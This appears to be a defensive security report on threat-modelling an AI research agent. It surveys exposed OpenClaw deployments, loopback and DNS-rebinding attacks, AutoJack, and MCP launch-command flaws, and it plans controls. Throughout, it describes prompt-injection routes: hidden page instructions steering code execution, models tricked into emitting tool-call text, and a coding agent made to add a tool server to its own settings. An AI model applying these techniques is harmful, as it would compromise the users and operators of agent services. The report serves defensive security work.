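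Excessive agency, giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that the 2025 edition broadened an older denial-of-service entry into unbounded consumption, which also covers attacks that run up the bill. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* says the new edition describes the risk as a cost asymmetry, because a request takes far fewer resources to send than to answer.

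OWASP published its separate list for agents in December 2025 as a 2026 edition, and in its September announcement it still treats that list as the companion to the new language-model list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the agent list's code-execution entry as agents generating or running unsafe code without proper isolation or review. Other entries cover tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chains, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* names the remaining two, hijacked goals and rogue agents.

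A team planning for both code execution and resource exhaustion needs both lists. The agent list names code execution but has no separate entry for resource exhaustion. The language-model list covers resource exhaustion, but its closest entry to code execution is improper output handling, in which an application passes a model's output to another component without checking it. That entry comes last, but a low position on a general list is weak evidence about the risk to a service that runs programs written by a model. The research agent's team should use the entries to check coverage and ignore the ranking.

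### The research agent's threat table

The team goes through its data flows, combines duplicate threats and checks the result against both OWASP lists. It leaves out misinformation, which it handles as a question of research quality. Every control below is still only planned.

| Threat | STRIDE class | Component that should stop it | Planned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger submits jobs, or someone uses another person's login | Spoofing | HTTP server | Check the caller's identity before a job enters the queue |
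| A user reads or changes another user's saved session | Information disclosure, tampering | Session store | Compare the session's owner with the caller at every read and write |
| Text in a page or saved session steers the model into a harmful tool call | Tampering | Tool dispatcher | Check every call against the tools and arguments the task allows, whatever the model's reason for making it |
| A program written by the model reads the service's keys or takes over the machine | Elevation of privilege | Code-running tool | Run programs in a sandbox with no keys and no access to sessions |
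| Somebody changes a launch command so that the service starts a different program | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Tool-server launcher | Make the settings file read-only to the service, and accept no launch command from a request |
| The model supplies an internal address and the download tool returns private data | Information disclosure | Download tool | Refuse internal addresses, including those reached through a redirect |
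| Long or looping tasks occupy all 50 workers and run up the model bill | Denial of service | Job queue, agent loop | Limit running jobs per user, and limit time, rounds and spending per task |
| Downloads and saved sessions fill the 500 GB disk | Denial of service | Download tool, session store | Limit the size of each file and the total for each user, and delete temporary files |
| A user denies starting a harmful job and the operator can't trace it | Repudiation | HTTP server, worker | Log the caller, job and tool calls where a worker can't alter them |

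While filling in the component column, the team noticed that the design recorded an owner in each saved session but never compared that owner with the person requesting the session, so it assigned that check to the session store. The team also found no control that would reliably stop the model from following hidden instructions, so in the row on harmful tool calls it placed the check after the model's reply.

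## Check who can reach the service and how it knows them

The first threat in the research agent's threat table is a stranger who submits jobs. The plan is to check the caller's identity before a job enters the queue, but a request passes through several points on its way to a tool, and developers can leave out a check at any of them.

Suppose someone asks the research agent's server to resume a saved session. The operating system delivers the request only if the service is listening on the address where it arrived. The service should then establish who sent it (authentication) and decide whether that person may resume sessions and owns this one (authorization). A worker then picks up the job, and its tools run with the service's authority. The download tool receives an address but no information about who asked for the download, so it can't make up for a check that the server skipped.

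Mistakes at these points are common in OpenClaw. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts its security failures using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Failures of authentication, authorization and privilege management make up 35.3% of them, compared with 16.7% for injection and 11.7% for execution. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts advisories by component. Of 470 advisories up to 15 April, 121 concern the WebSocket interface of OpenClaw's central service, including 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. (A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages at any time.) A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories, so the counts partly reflect where people looked.

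### Which addresses the service listens on

When a service starts, it binds to an address, which tells the operating system which connections to pass to it. If it binds to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 (also named "localhost"), only programs on the same machine can connect. If it binds to 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections on all of the machine's network interfaces, which may include wired, wireless and virtual container networks. Home routers usually block incoming connections from the internet, but a rented cloud server may have a public address and no firewall in front of it.

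A container normally has its own loopback interface, which the host machine can't reach. Developers therefore tend to bind services to all interfaces inside the container and rely on the host's settings to control who can connect. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes the product's current default as loopback on an ordinary machine and all interfaces in a container. The same page warns that connections to a port published by Docker go through forwarding rules, so the usual firewall rules for incoming traffic may not cover them. IPv6 needs separate rules. A port can still be reachable after an operator blocks it in the firewall, so it is worth scanning the machine from outside.

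### OpenClaw's exposed control panels

*Beyond the Hype*, first published on 9 February 2026 by the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, is the best-known count of agents left open to the internet. To find them, the company searched for the icon that OpenClaw's control panel sends to browsers.

Press figures from that day conflict. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported 28,663 internet addresses with exposed panels, 12,812 instances open to remote code execution, and 63% of deployments "exploitable". But 12,812 is 45% of the addresses, or 32% of the 40,214 instances that Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported at them. The Infosecurity article described the 63% as "vulnerable", so that figure may include flaws that don't allow code execution.

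SecurityScorecard has since updated its report, and the current version does not contain the 63% figure. It lists 42,900 addresses and 15,200 instances that appear open to remote code execution. It gives the share as 35.4%, which matches those two numbers and is the percentage to cite. The original February count of 12,812 can be cited without a percentage.

Even the 35.4% figure needs some care, because a matching icon shows only that a control panel answers at an address, and the panel may still ask for a password. The total also depends heavily on who counts and when. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, found over 17,500 exposed instances with a particular flaw on 3 February. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March of more than 500,000 internet-facing instances, more than 15,000 of them directly exploitable. The counts of exploitable machines are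 fairly close, but the totals differ more than tenfold.

The cause is also disputed. SecurityScorecard blames a default that made OpenClaw listen on all interfaces. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a third party's review of the code, found that a plain installation of the February 2026 version listened on loopback. Only the supplied Docker configuration opened the service to the local network, and the program would not start beyond loopback without a token or password. However, 78% of the panels whose titles SecurityScorecard could read still carried one of the product's two earlier names, so they were older than the code under review. The reviewer accepts that older versions may have been more permissive, so both accounts could be right about different versions.

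An attacker who took over one of these installations gained access to whatever its agent could use, including stored keys, files and messaging accounts. On 29 January, OpenClaw's maintainers released fixes for the three flaws that SecurityScorecard later highlighted in its report, but the fixes don't protect installations that nobody updates. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, who leads its threat research, said exposure usually falls after a first scan but rose here as more people adopted the product.

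### Ruflo's tools without a login

Ruflo coordinates groups of coding agents. It used a bridge to accept MCP requests over the network and pass them to its tools. The Hacker News reported that the bridge exposed 233 tools, including one that runs shell commands, and required no login. The supplied Docker configuration bound the bridge to all network interfaces. Anyone who could reach the port could run commands with a single request. The flaw, CVE-2026-59726, has the maximum severity score of 10.0.

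The commands ran inside the bridge's container, which gave the host some protection. But the container also held the keys to the model providers, so an attacker could run agents at the owner's expense. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail*, an attacker could also alter the stored patterns that Ruflo's agents learn from. An update can't undo that, so Noma Security, whose researchers found the flaw, advised owners to replace their keys, inspect the stored memory and rebuild the containers from a clean image. The same configuration also left the database open on all interfaces, so a login on the bridge alone would not have protected users' conversations.

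The maintainer fixed the flaw in version 3.16.3 within a day of Noma's report on 30 June 2026. The bridge now binds to loopback by default. According to Forkast, it also refuses to start on a public address unless the operator has set a token. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no known exploitation as of 9 July, in an assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726*.

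A smaller project, MCP Connect, had a login, but it was optional. GitLab's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026) explains that if the operator set no token, which was the default, the server printed a warning but still accepted every caller and would start any program the caller named. OSV's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026) recommends making a missing token a fatal error at startup and refusing all requests if the token is empty, which security engineers call failing closed. The code change is small, and an operator who forgets to set a token will notice at once because the service won't start.

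### Authorization for each route

A route is an address within a service that leads to a particular function, such as submitting a question or cancelling a job. Developers often put authentication in middleware, code that runs before every route. Middleware usually allows exceptions because some routes, such as health checks, have to work without a login. If a developer exempts a whole group of routes on the assumption that each will do its own authentication, any route that doesn't is open to everyone.

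Even when every route requires authentication, the service still has to limit what each caller may do. In OpenClaw, anyone with the shared token has full control through the HTTP interface, even if they request narrower permissions. This suits a product with one owner. OpenClaw's guidance is to share the token only with trusted people and to run separate installations for groups that don't trust each other. The research agent will have many users on one installation, so it needs to identify which user is calling.

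### Requests from the same machine

Some services skip the login for requests that arrive over loopback, on the assumption that only the machine's owner can send them. This assumption fails when a reverse proxy runs on the same machine, as it often does, because the proxy forwards every visitor's request from the internet to the application over loopback.

An advisory in GitLab's database describes a server in which this happened. The server treated forwarded requests as the local developer's and gave the public access to production data without a login. The maintainers changed the server so that, in production, it trusts loopback only if the operator explicitly allows it, and treats forwarded visitors as remote.

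Proxies usually add a header, a labelled line at the start of a request, that gives the original caller's address. The caller can send the same header with a false address, so the proxy should overwrite the header instead of adding to it, and the application should accept it only from proxies that the operator has listed. OpenClaw now follows this rule and does not treat a loopback request as local if it carries signs of forwarding.

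### Why a web page can get past loopback

A web page open in the user's browser can also send requests to services on the same machine, even if the page comes from an untrusted site. The browser runs the page's scripts on the user's computer, so their requests to a local port come from the local machine, and binding the service to loopback does not stop them.

Browsers restrict such requests by origin, which is the protocol, host name and port a page came from. They generally stop a page from reading another origin's replies unless that origin permits it, but they still let the page send some kinds of request. A request that starts a tool can do damage even if the page can't read the reply. For WebSockets, the browser sends the page's origin in a header, and the server has to decide whether to accept the connection. A server that doesn't check the header will accept a connection from any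 page the user visits. Some browsers now ask the user before a public page contacts a local address, but developers can't assume that every user has one of these browsers.

SecurityScorecard explains that a flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker steal a user's authentication token and take control of the agent after the user clicked one malicious link, even if the installation listened only on loopback. A token protects a service only if the web interface keeps it from other sites.

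DNS rebinding gets around the browser's rule about origins. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates host names into network addresses, and whoever owns a name decides which address it leads to. The user opens a page on the attacker's site, and the attacker then changes the DNS record so that the site's name leads to 127.0.0.1, the user's own machine. When the page next contacts its own site, the browser connects to the local service instead. The name hasn't changed, so the browser treats the page and the service as one origin and lets the page read the service's replies.

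The browser still puts the attacker's host name in the request's Host header, so a service can defend itself by accepting only the host names it expects. Comparing the Origin header with the Host header is not enough, because after rebinding both can contain the attacker's name. OpenClaw has a setting that falls back on the Host header to judge a page's origin, and labels it dangerous. Requiring a login also helps, as long as the page can't obtain the secret.

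### AutoJack

AutoGen Studio is Microsoft's web interface for trying out groups of agents. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a technique called AutoJack that let a web page run programs on a developer's machine through AutoGen Studio. The attack only required an agent on that machine to open the page, for example because someone had asked for a summary of it.

AutoJack depended on three faults in the part of AutoGen Studio that connects to tool servers. The WebSocket there accepted connections whose origin was the local machine. The login middleware skipped its routes, which were supposed to do their own checks but didn't, so turning on a login protected the rest of the application but not this connection. The connection also started whatever program the request specified, which the demonstration used to open a calculator on the desktop.

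Microsoft argues that the origin check would have stopped a page in a person's browser but not one in an agent's, because whatever the agent opens shares the machine's local identity. This seems to conflict with how browsers normally work, since a browser controlled by an agent should also send the page's real origin. The argument is stronger for an agent's other tools, because a program that the agent runs can open a connection itself and put any origin in the header. An origin check relies on the browser to set that header correctly, so it can't protect a service from such programs.

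The maintainers put the routes behind the normal login and moved the launch settings from the connection address to the server, which now looks them up by a random identifier and rejects unknown identifiers. The faulty code never reached a packaged release, so only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its main branch during a certain period were exposed. AutoJack is evidence of a weak design pattern, but it has no reported victims. The research agent's design has the same combination of parts, because its download tool opens web pages written by strangers and its tool servers may be listening locally.

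### Does a loopback service need a login?

In February, OpenClaw did not require a login for a service on loopback, which the reviewer of SecurityScorecard's report defends as a design choice for a trusted machine. A good argument for this choice is that a malicious program running under the owner's account can already read the owner's files, usually including any file that holds the token, so a login would not keep it out. A login would also add a setup step for people who only want to try the software.

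Microsoft advises developers never to leave a sensitive control interface on loopback without authentication. This advice fits the cases above better, because the callers in them had less access than the owner's own programs. A token stops a web page, which can open a connection but can't read the token file. It also stops another account on the machine, if the file's permissions are right, and an agent tool that runs under a separate account. OpenClaw now generates a token during setup, even for loopback.

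### Five ways to receive requests

A team can avoid most of these faults by deciding how requests will arrive before it writes a server. Workers can poll (check at intervals) for new jobs, as in Pangolin Scale, so the system needs no listener. Alternatively, programs on the same machine can connect through a local socket, which is a special file. File permissions control which accounts can open the socket, and an ordinary web page cannot open it.

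A third choice is a loopback port with host and origin checks, and a fourth is a network service that authenticates its callers. The team can also put a gateway in front of the service. Every request must pass through the gateway, which can refuse it.

| Choice | What it costs | Which failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No listener, workers poll | A short wait before each job, and a queue to protect | Anyone who can write to the queue can start a job |
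| Local socket | Browsers and remote users need another way in | Any program under a permitted account can connect, including one that the agent starts |
| Loopback with host and origin checks | A list of accepted names to maintain; remote users need a tunnel or proxy | Programs on the machine can forge both headers |
| Authenticated network service | User accounts, encryption, replacement of old secrets, and a check on every route | Stolen logins, a route that lacks the check, and flaws that callers can reach before they log in |
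| Gateway in front | One more component to run and update | A flaw in the gateway, or a path that goes around it |

A gateway lets the team write the login check once for every service behind it, but a mistake in the gateway can affect all of them. GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026) describes a gateway for MCP traffic in which one kind of request skipped the session check and let the caller choose where the gateway sent it. Only a shared secret protected that path, and the program's public source code contained a default value for that secret. The services behind a gateway should therefore still verify who is calling.

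Polling is the safest choice for the workers, but it moves the problem to whatever fills the queue. Polling may be enough for an agent that takes jobs from one company's internal system. If members of the public send questions to the agent, some part of the service has to listen for them.

### The research agent's entrance

The team decides to expose as little as possible, so only a gateway will have a public address. It will handle encryption and send users to an existing login provider, so the team doesn't have to store passwords. The HTTP server will sit behind the gateway on a private address. The gateway will attach a signed statement of the user's identity to each request, and the server will verify the signature instead of trusting the connection. The workers will poll the queue and won't accept incoming connections. They can take jobs and return results but can't create jobs, so a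 program that takes over a worker can't submit work in someone else's name.

Every route will require a login except a health check that reveals only whether the server is running. Users may see, resume or cancel only their own jobs and sessions, and the session store will repeat the ownership check that the team added to its threat table. Browsers may attach a user's login cookie to a request that another site's page started, so the server will also check the origin of every request that changes something. The team will put the page that shows running tasks behind the same login or remove it before launch.

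The two tool servers will communicate with the worker through pipes, which connect two programs directly without a port. The download and code-running tools will run under a different account from the server and won't be able to reach the server's private address or the queue. Otherwise, a downloaded page could make the agent connect to its own service, as in AutoJack.

This design takes more work than a shared password, which would be enough for a short demonstration among colleagues. The team rejects the password because the server couldn't tell users apart, and saved sessions need owners. The gateway and login provider can also fail, and if the provider is down, nobody can submit a question. The team accepts that risk because the alternative is to let callers in without identifying them.

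The team can write several tests before the server exists. One tries to start the service without its secrets and passes only if the service does not start. Another reads the list of routes from the program and calls each one, including WebSockets, without a login, so it will also cover routes added later. A third sends requests with unexpected host names and origins. After every change to the container or firewall settings, the team will also scan the machine from outside over IPv4 and IPv6. It will also try to reach the server from inside the code-running tool.

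## Find where the model's output is executed

A login will let the research agent's server identify which user asked each question, but not who wrote the pages the agent reads to answer it. Those pages can affect what the agent runs.

Suppose a logged-in user asks how electricity prices have changed in two countries. The download tool fetches a page of figures, and the model writes a short Python program to compare them. If the page contains a hidden instruction, the model may write a different program, and the code-running tool will execute it. Authentication and authorization have both worked, because the user is genuine and is allowed to run calculations, but neither applies to the author of the page.

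In versions of the agent framework Agno up to 2.5.8, the Python and shell tools passed arguments written by the model straight to functions that execute them, according to *CVE-2026-37003* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An attacker needed no login and could put instructions for the model in a web page or document.

A team can start by listing the operations that can do damage, which security researchers call sinks. These include executing code, starting a program, querying a database and writing a file. The team can then trace each sink's input back to see whether the model can supply it. This is quicker than starting from the places where outside text can enter, because an agent usually has fewer sinks.

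### Code execution on purpose and by accident

A Python or shell tool is supposed to run what the model writes, so fixing the tool's code will not remove the risk. The developers have to decide which tasks need the tool and limit what the programs it runs can reach, usually with a sandbox.

In other cases nobody planned to run the model's text. One cause is a parser that evaluates the reply. A developer who asks the model for a list of numbers has to turn the text of the reply into a list the program can use. Python's `eval` function does this by evaluating the text as code, so it also runs any other expression in the reply. A parser for a data-only format such as JSON avoids the problem. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the framework Langroid, where the model filled in a field meant for a calculation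 on a table. The program evaluated that field, so an attacker who influenced the model could run commands on the host.

MetaGPT, another agent framework, has a similar fault. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Foundation Agents MetaGPT actionoutput_str_to_mapping Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a function that executes a string as Python without checking it. The Zero Day Initiative, a bug-reporting programme run by the security company Trend, told the maintainers in September 2025, asked twice for an update, and published in January 2026 with no fix to recommend, only advice to restrict who can interact with the product. The official record at MITRE lists version 0.8.1 as affected, with no login required and a severity of 9.8. The US cybersecurity agency had recorded no exploitation by 23 January. Both records refer to a "user-supplied string" and do not mention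 the model, so this is not a proven case of prompt injection, although the fix is the same whoever supplies the string.

A second cause is a command built by joining strings. The program inserts a value, such as a file name, into a line of text and passes the whole line to a shell. The shell processes the value the same way as the developer's text. Because it treats some characters as the end of one command and the start of the next, a value containing those characters can add a command. OSV's *GHSA-2763-cj5r-c79m* (2026) records such a flaw in PraisonAI with a severity of 9.6. The inserted text could come from a user, a workflow file or a tool call generated by the model.

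Path traversal can also lead to code execution if the model chooses where a tool saves a file. OpenHarness had a permission checker meant to keep its agents out of forbidden locations. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, four of OpenHarness's file tools did not pass the path to the checker, so an attacker who influenced the agent could get around the deny rules.

### Why the model can't do the checking

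Models refuse many dangerous requests, but their refusal is an unreliable control because hostile text in the prompt can influence the model's decision. A second model that reviews the first one's tool calls has the same weakness if it reads that text or anything derived from it.

Even a very high refusal rate leaves a busy service exposed. Suppose a model ignored 999 of every 1,000 hostile instructions. The research agent can finish 750 tasks an hour, so an attacker who could get an instruction into every task would expect one success about every 80 minutes. The attacker could also study the failures and write better instructions, which this estimate doesn't account for.

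Sometimes an attacker can get a tool to run by asking the model for something that looks harmless. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) describes a study called ToFu, in which researchers got models to repeat text containing a tool's name and arguments. If the repeated text matched the surrounding framework's format for tool calls, the framework ran the tool. The researchers reproduced this in six frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. They concluded that a tool must treat its arguments as potentially hostile even when they arrive through the agent's normal workflow.

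### What researchers have counted

Systematic study of these flaws began only a few years ago. Ma and colleagues cite the 2024 LLMSmith paper, on remote code execution in applications built on language models, and the 2025 AgentFuzz paper, on automatically detecting "taint-style" flaws in agents. In a taint-style flaw, data from an attacker reaches a sink without an adequate check. Ma and colleagues argue that such studies defined flaws to suit their own detection tools, and that broader datasets mixed these flaws with ordinary bugs in AI software.

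The LiLCVE dataset classes a vulnerability as "LLM-in-the-loop" if an attacker can exploit it only through something the model does, such as writing a query or choosing a tool. A program that runs hidden code when it loads a model file has an ordinary flaw, because the damage happens before the model produces any text. The researchers collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components covered by Huntr, which pays people to report bugs in AI software. Five reviewers labelled each record independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 116 relevant vulnerabilities, 41 with the model in the loop and 75 ordinary ones in the surrounding software.

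Of the 41, 27 were injection or execution weaknesses. The ordinary flaws were more often path traversal, web-request faults and resource exhaustion. A team that worries only about prompts would miss most of the problems in this dataset. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that the model was a necessary step in only 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities in an earlier collection.

The flaws that involved the model tended to be more serious than ordinary flaws in AI software. About 51% were critical, but the size of the difference is unclear because the paper's abstract gives 15.5 percentage points and its results section gives 28.8. The sample is also small and comes from projects that attract bug hunters.

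Tool servers have received more attention this year, with very different results. ToFu tested 273 open-source MCP servers containing 3,405 tools. Its program used a model to read each tool's description, select suitable checks and suggest starting inputs. The program then generated many more inputs and ran the tool on them. Ordinary code, not the model, checked whether the tool had broken a rule, for example by reading a file outside the folder its description limited it to. The study verified 253 flaws, which affected 343 tools on 118 servers, or about 43% of the servers tested.

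*VIPER-MCP* (2026) found 106 previously unknown flaws across 39,884 server repositories, about one for every 376. The gap is much less surprising given that the two projects counted different things. *VIPER-MCP* confirmed every flaw by carrying an attack through an agent to the sink. *ToFu* tested whether tools kept their documented promises, and its total includes log injection and data leaks as well as ways to run commands. It didn't confirm that each server could be exploited in use. A team choosing a server can treat the 43% as a reason to test the tool's restrictions itself, but not as the probability that a stranger can take over the server.

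Counts of published flaws are much lower, partly because public records are hard to search. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) narrowed 119 candidate CVE records to 24 that concerned MCP, most of them of high or critical severity. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 53 flaws in 45 servers by also searching projects' advisories and issue reports. Academic work on this part of an agent is also thin. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that 4.7%, or about four, were mainly about tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escape. About two-thirds were about attacks on what the model reads, such as prompt injection.

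### Which fixes hold, and where they fail

Removing the tool is the most dependable fix, because a web page can't cause an agent to run a shell command if the agent has no way to start a shell. But the agent also loses whatever the tool was useful for, and another tool may offer the same ability. For example, removing a shell tool but keeping one that runs Python probably helps little, since Python can start other programs.

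An agent that must start programs can do so without a shell by passing the program's name and each argument as separate items. Characters that would separate commands in a shell then have no special effect. Network-AI, which coordinates agents, switched to this method after the failure of its allowlist, which its threat model listed as the main control against a compromised agent. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54051* explains that Network-AI compared the text of a command with permitted patterns and then gave the same text to a shell. A pattern that permitted any use of one program also matched text in which a second command followed the first. Since version 5.9.1, Network-AI has started programs directly and rejected unquoted shell punctuation.

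Starting a program directly doesn't help if the program can run code or has an option that makes it do so. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) found that attacks through a permitted command's options are common against agents. An allowlist of program names therefore has to restrict options too, which is tedious for a program with dozens of them. The check also has to cover the whole command. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-1881* describes an early version of AutoGPT that checked only the first word, and rates the flaw at 9.8.

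Typed arguments work well when the possible values are few or simple. A tool can declare that it expects a whole number, or one of four currencies, and reject anything else. Typed arguments offer much less protection for text, since a file path, a web address and a database query are all strings. The ToFu study found tools that accepted unsafe arguments that matched their declared format. A tool that receives a path still has to work out where it leads and check that the location is inside the folder the tool may use.

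A denylist names what is forbidden, so it fails when the developer forgets something. The agent framework AG2 used one to filter commands before they reached a shell, but it missed some of the characters that separate one command from the next. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026), a copy of the CVE record with added analysis, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 and lists version 1.1.1 as fixed. It listed no evidence of attacks when the record came out on 5 November. The score is lower because the attacker needs a basic login, but strangers can get one on a service open to the public. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported a similar bypass of a denylist in MS-Agent, where the hostile text could come from content the agent was reading.

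A denylist can also block harmless work. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, LlamaIndex ran database queries written by a model, and an attacker could use one kind of query to create files. An automated repair tool added a filter for a dangerous keyword, but the filter also rejected harmless queries that used the word as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database feature that blocks the operation however the query is worded. Their fix works at the sink, so it doesn't depend on predicting every dangerous query.

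The researchers saw this mistake repeatedly when they asked five repair tools, each with four models, to fix the flaws in LiLCVE. The tools fixed about 26% of the flaws with the model in the loop. Among the 571 failed attempts, 219 left the software working but still open to attack, and 120 blocked the attack but broke normal use. Newer models may do better, but a team that uses a coding agent to write its patches should still test that each patch blocks the attack and preserves normal use. The team should also check whether the patch guards the sink or only one route to it.

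Human approval can stop a harmful command if the person sees the exact command, has time to understand it, and the model can't control the approval step. According to thenote.app's *CVE-2026-18733*, the shell tool in Strands Agents Tools asked for approval, but the model could supply a setting that turned the request off. A queued job may also have nobody present to approve it.

Advisories often recommend several of these measures together. For PraisonAI, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-461* (2026) lists rejecting dangerous characters, passing arguments separately, allowing only trusted commands, requiring shell execution to be explicitly enabled, and logging every command. If a team has time for only one of these, passing arguments separately is a better start than rejecting characters, because there is then no shell to interpret those characters. Logging helps a team investigate an attack afterwards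 but doesn't prevent it.

### Auditing the research agent's tools

The research agent's team uses Ma and colleagues' five categories to look for sinks in its own design.

| What happens to the model's output | Flaws among the 41 | Where the research agent does this |
|---|---|---|
| The program executes it as code or an expression | 20 | The code-running tool, and any parser that evaluates a reply |
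| A database runs it as a query | 7 | Nowhere yet; the session store would if the model could search it |
| It selects a tool or supplies the arguments | 7 | The download tool's address and file name, and calls to both tool servers |
| A page displays it as formatted content | 4 | The web page that will show the finished answer |
| A parser or dispatcher interprets it | 3 | The code that turns a reply into a tool call |

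The fourth row is new to the team, because the command-line version prints plain text. On a web page, a script hidden in an answer could run in the user's browser with that user's login. The server will therefore remove scripts and unsafe links when it builds the page. Ma and colleagues describe a chat program that was patched to clean messages at an earlier step, but one type of message bypassed that step.

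The team considers removing the code-running tool, since a calculator with a fixed set of operations would be enough for comparing electricity prices. It keeps the tool because some users need statistical methods that nobody can list in advance. The server will switch the tool on only for jobs whose users asked for calculations, and no argument the model passes to the tool can change this. The team will assume that some of the model's programs are hostile and rely on the sandbox to contain them. It decides against searching the programs for dangerous words because Python offers too many ways to do the same thing, and a harmless program may contain any of those words.

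The rest of the code-running tool needs ordinary precautions. A JSON parser will read the model's tool call, and the tool will reject any call with unexpected fields. The tool will save the program to a file and start Python directly, without passing any of the model's text through a shell. The program's output will go back into the prompt as text, and no other component may treat it as a command or a setting.

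The audit reveals a flaw in the download tool, which was written for the command line. The tool joins the address to the name of a separate download program and passes the result to a shell. A malicious page that gets the model to request a specially written address could therefore run a command on the user's machine today, even without the code-running tool. The team replaces the shell command with a Python networking library and releases the fix to current users without waiting for the service.

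The download tool also lets the model suggest a file name. The new version will generate its own name and keep the suggestion only as a label to show the user. It will resolve any links in the path first and refuse to write outside the job's folder. It will never run a downloaded file. Reading the file is also risky, because a flaw in the software that extracts text from a PDF can let a hostile document run code with no help from the model. Ma and colleagues would class that as an ordinary flaw. The team will run the extraction software in a sandbox as well.

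The team can test all of this without a live model. Ma and colleagues fed prepared replies to the software under test because they were studying what happens after a model produces something harmful. The team will do the same for each sink and add harmless cases that look suspicious, such as a paper whose title includes the name of a shell command. The automated build will also search for functions that evaluate text or start a shell, and fail if it finds one that a reviewer hasn't approved. That search covers only the team's own code, so someone will still have to check what the libraries and the two tool servers do with the text they receive.

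## Find the settings, plug-ins and saved files that can start programs

The research agent's service will start its two tool servers from the settings file before the model produces any output. If someone has altered a launch command in that file, checks on the model's output won't catch it because the command doesn't come from the model.

A setting that specifies which program to run is harmless if the person who edits it also owns the account that runs the program, since that person could have started it anyway. It becomes dangerous when the service accepts the setting from someone with less access, which can happen through a web form for adding tools, an imported project, a downloaded plug-in, or an agent that can edit files.

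### How an MCP client starts a tool server

An MCP client is the part of an agent that connects to tool servers. It can connect to a server over the network, or it can start one on the same machine and exchange messages through that program's standard input and output. MCP calls the second method stdio. The developer gives the client a program's name and arguments, and the client starts the program, usually with the client's own privileges.

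The client has to run the program to find out whether it is a tool server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that if the command names some other program, the client reports an error, but only after that program has run. Such an error in the log therefore doesn't mean that the program failed to start.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, the protocol was originally used for a single application communicating with a process on the same machine. In that setup, the user normally controls both the settings and the computer. Several hosted products later added web forms that use the same method to start processes.

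### The routes that OX Security found

OX Security, which sells software-security tools, published its findings on 15 April 2026. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists four routes an attacker could use to supply the command. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also has four, but lists a hidden connection type instead of marketplaces, so the table has five rows.

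| How the attacker supplies the command | Where OX reported it | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| A form or request for adding a tool server | LangFlow, GPT Researcher, LiteLLM, Agent Zero, LangBot, Fay, Bisheng, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat | Accept no launch command from users |
| The arguments of a program on an allowlist | Flowise, Upsonic | Fix the arguments as well as the program |
| Text that makes a coding agent edit its own settings | Windsurf; other coding tools required a user's approval | Keep the settings where the agent can't write |
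| A request for a connection type that the form doesn't show | DocsGPT, Letta | Reject stdio on the server |
| A package in a marketplace | 9 of the 11 registries that OX tried | Review each package and install a fixed version |

The access needed for the first route varied. LangFlow, a tool for building agents, gave a session token to any visitor. Bisheng required an account but let anyone register. LiteLLM required a login, and its maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7. GPT Researcher is closest to this report's example because it also answers questions by reading sources. OX reported that a malicious web page could start a program on the machine of someone running GPT Researcher locally.

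Flowise's developers foresaw the problem, so they permitted only certain programs and removed special characters. But one permitted program had an option that runs another command. Upsonic's allowlist failed the same way, and its maintainers added a warning in response.

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent that could write to the file listing its tool servers. Hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent add a server to the list, and Windsurf would then launch it without asking the user. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot required at least one approval, and their makers do not consider a change that the user approved to be a vulnerability. OX objects that people may approve the edit without knowing what it contains, which is a fair criticism if the approval screen hides the command.

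In DocsGPT and Letta, the form offered only network connections, but the server still accepted stdio if a request specified it. Both companies have patched their hosted services. The mistake is easy to repeat because a developer who removes an option from a form may forget that callers can send requests without using the form.

To test the marketplace route, OX submitted a harmless package, and nine registries accepted it. This is evidence of weak review, but it doesn't show how many people would have installed the package.

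### Where the figure of 200,000 comes from

OX reported more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the researchers found the 7,000 by scanning public addresses for servers with stdio active, then extrapolated to 200,000. They therefore did not observe most of the instances in the larger figure.

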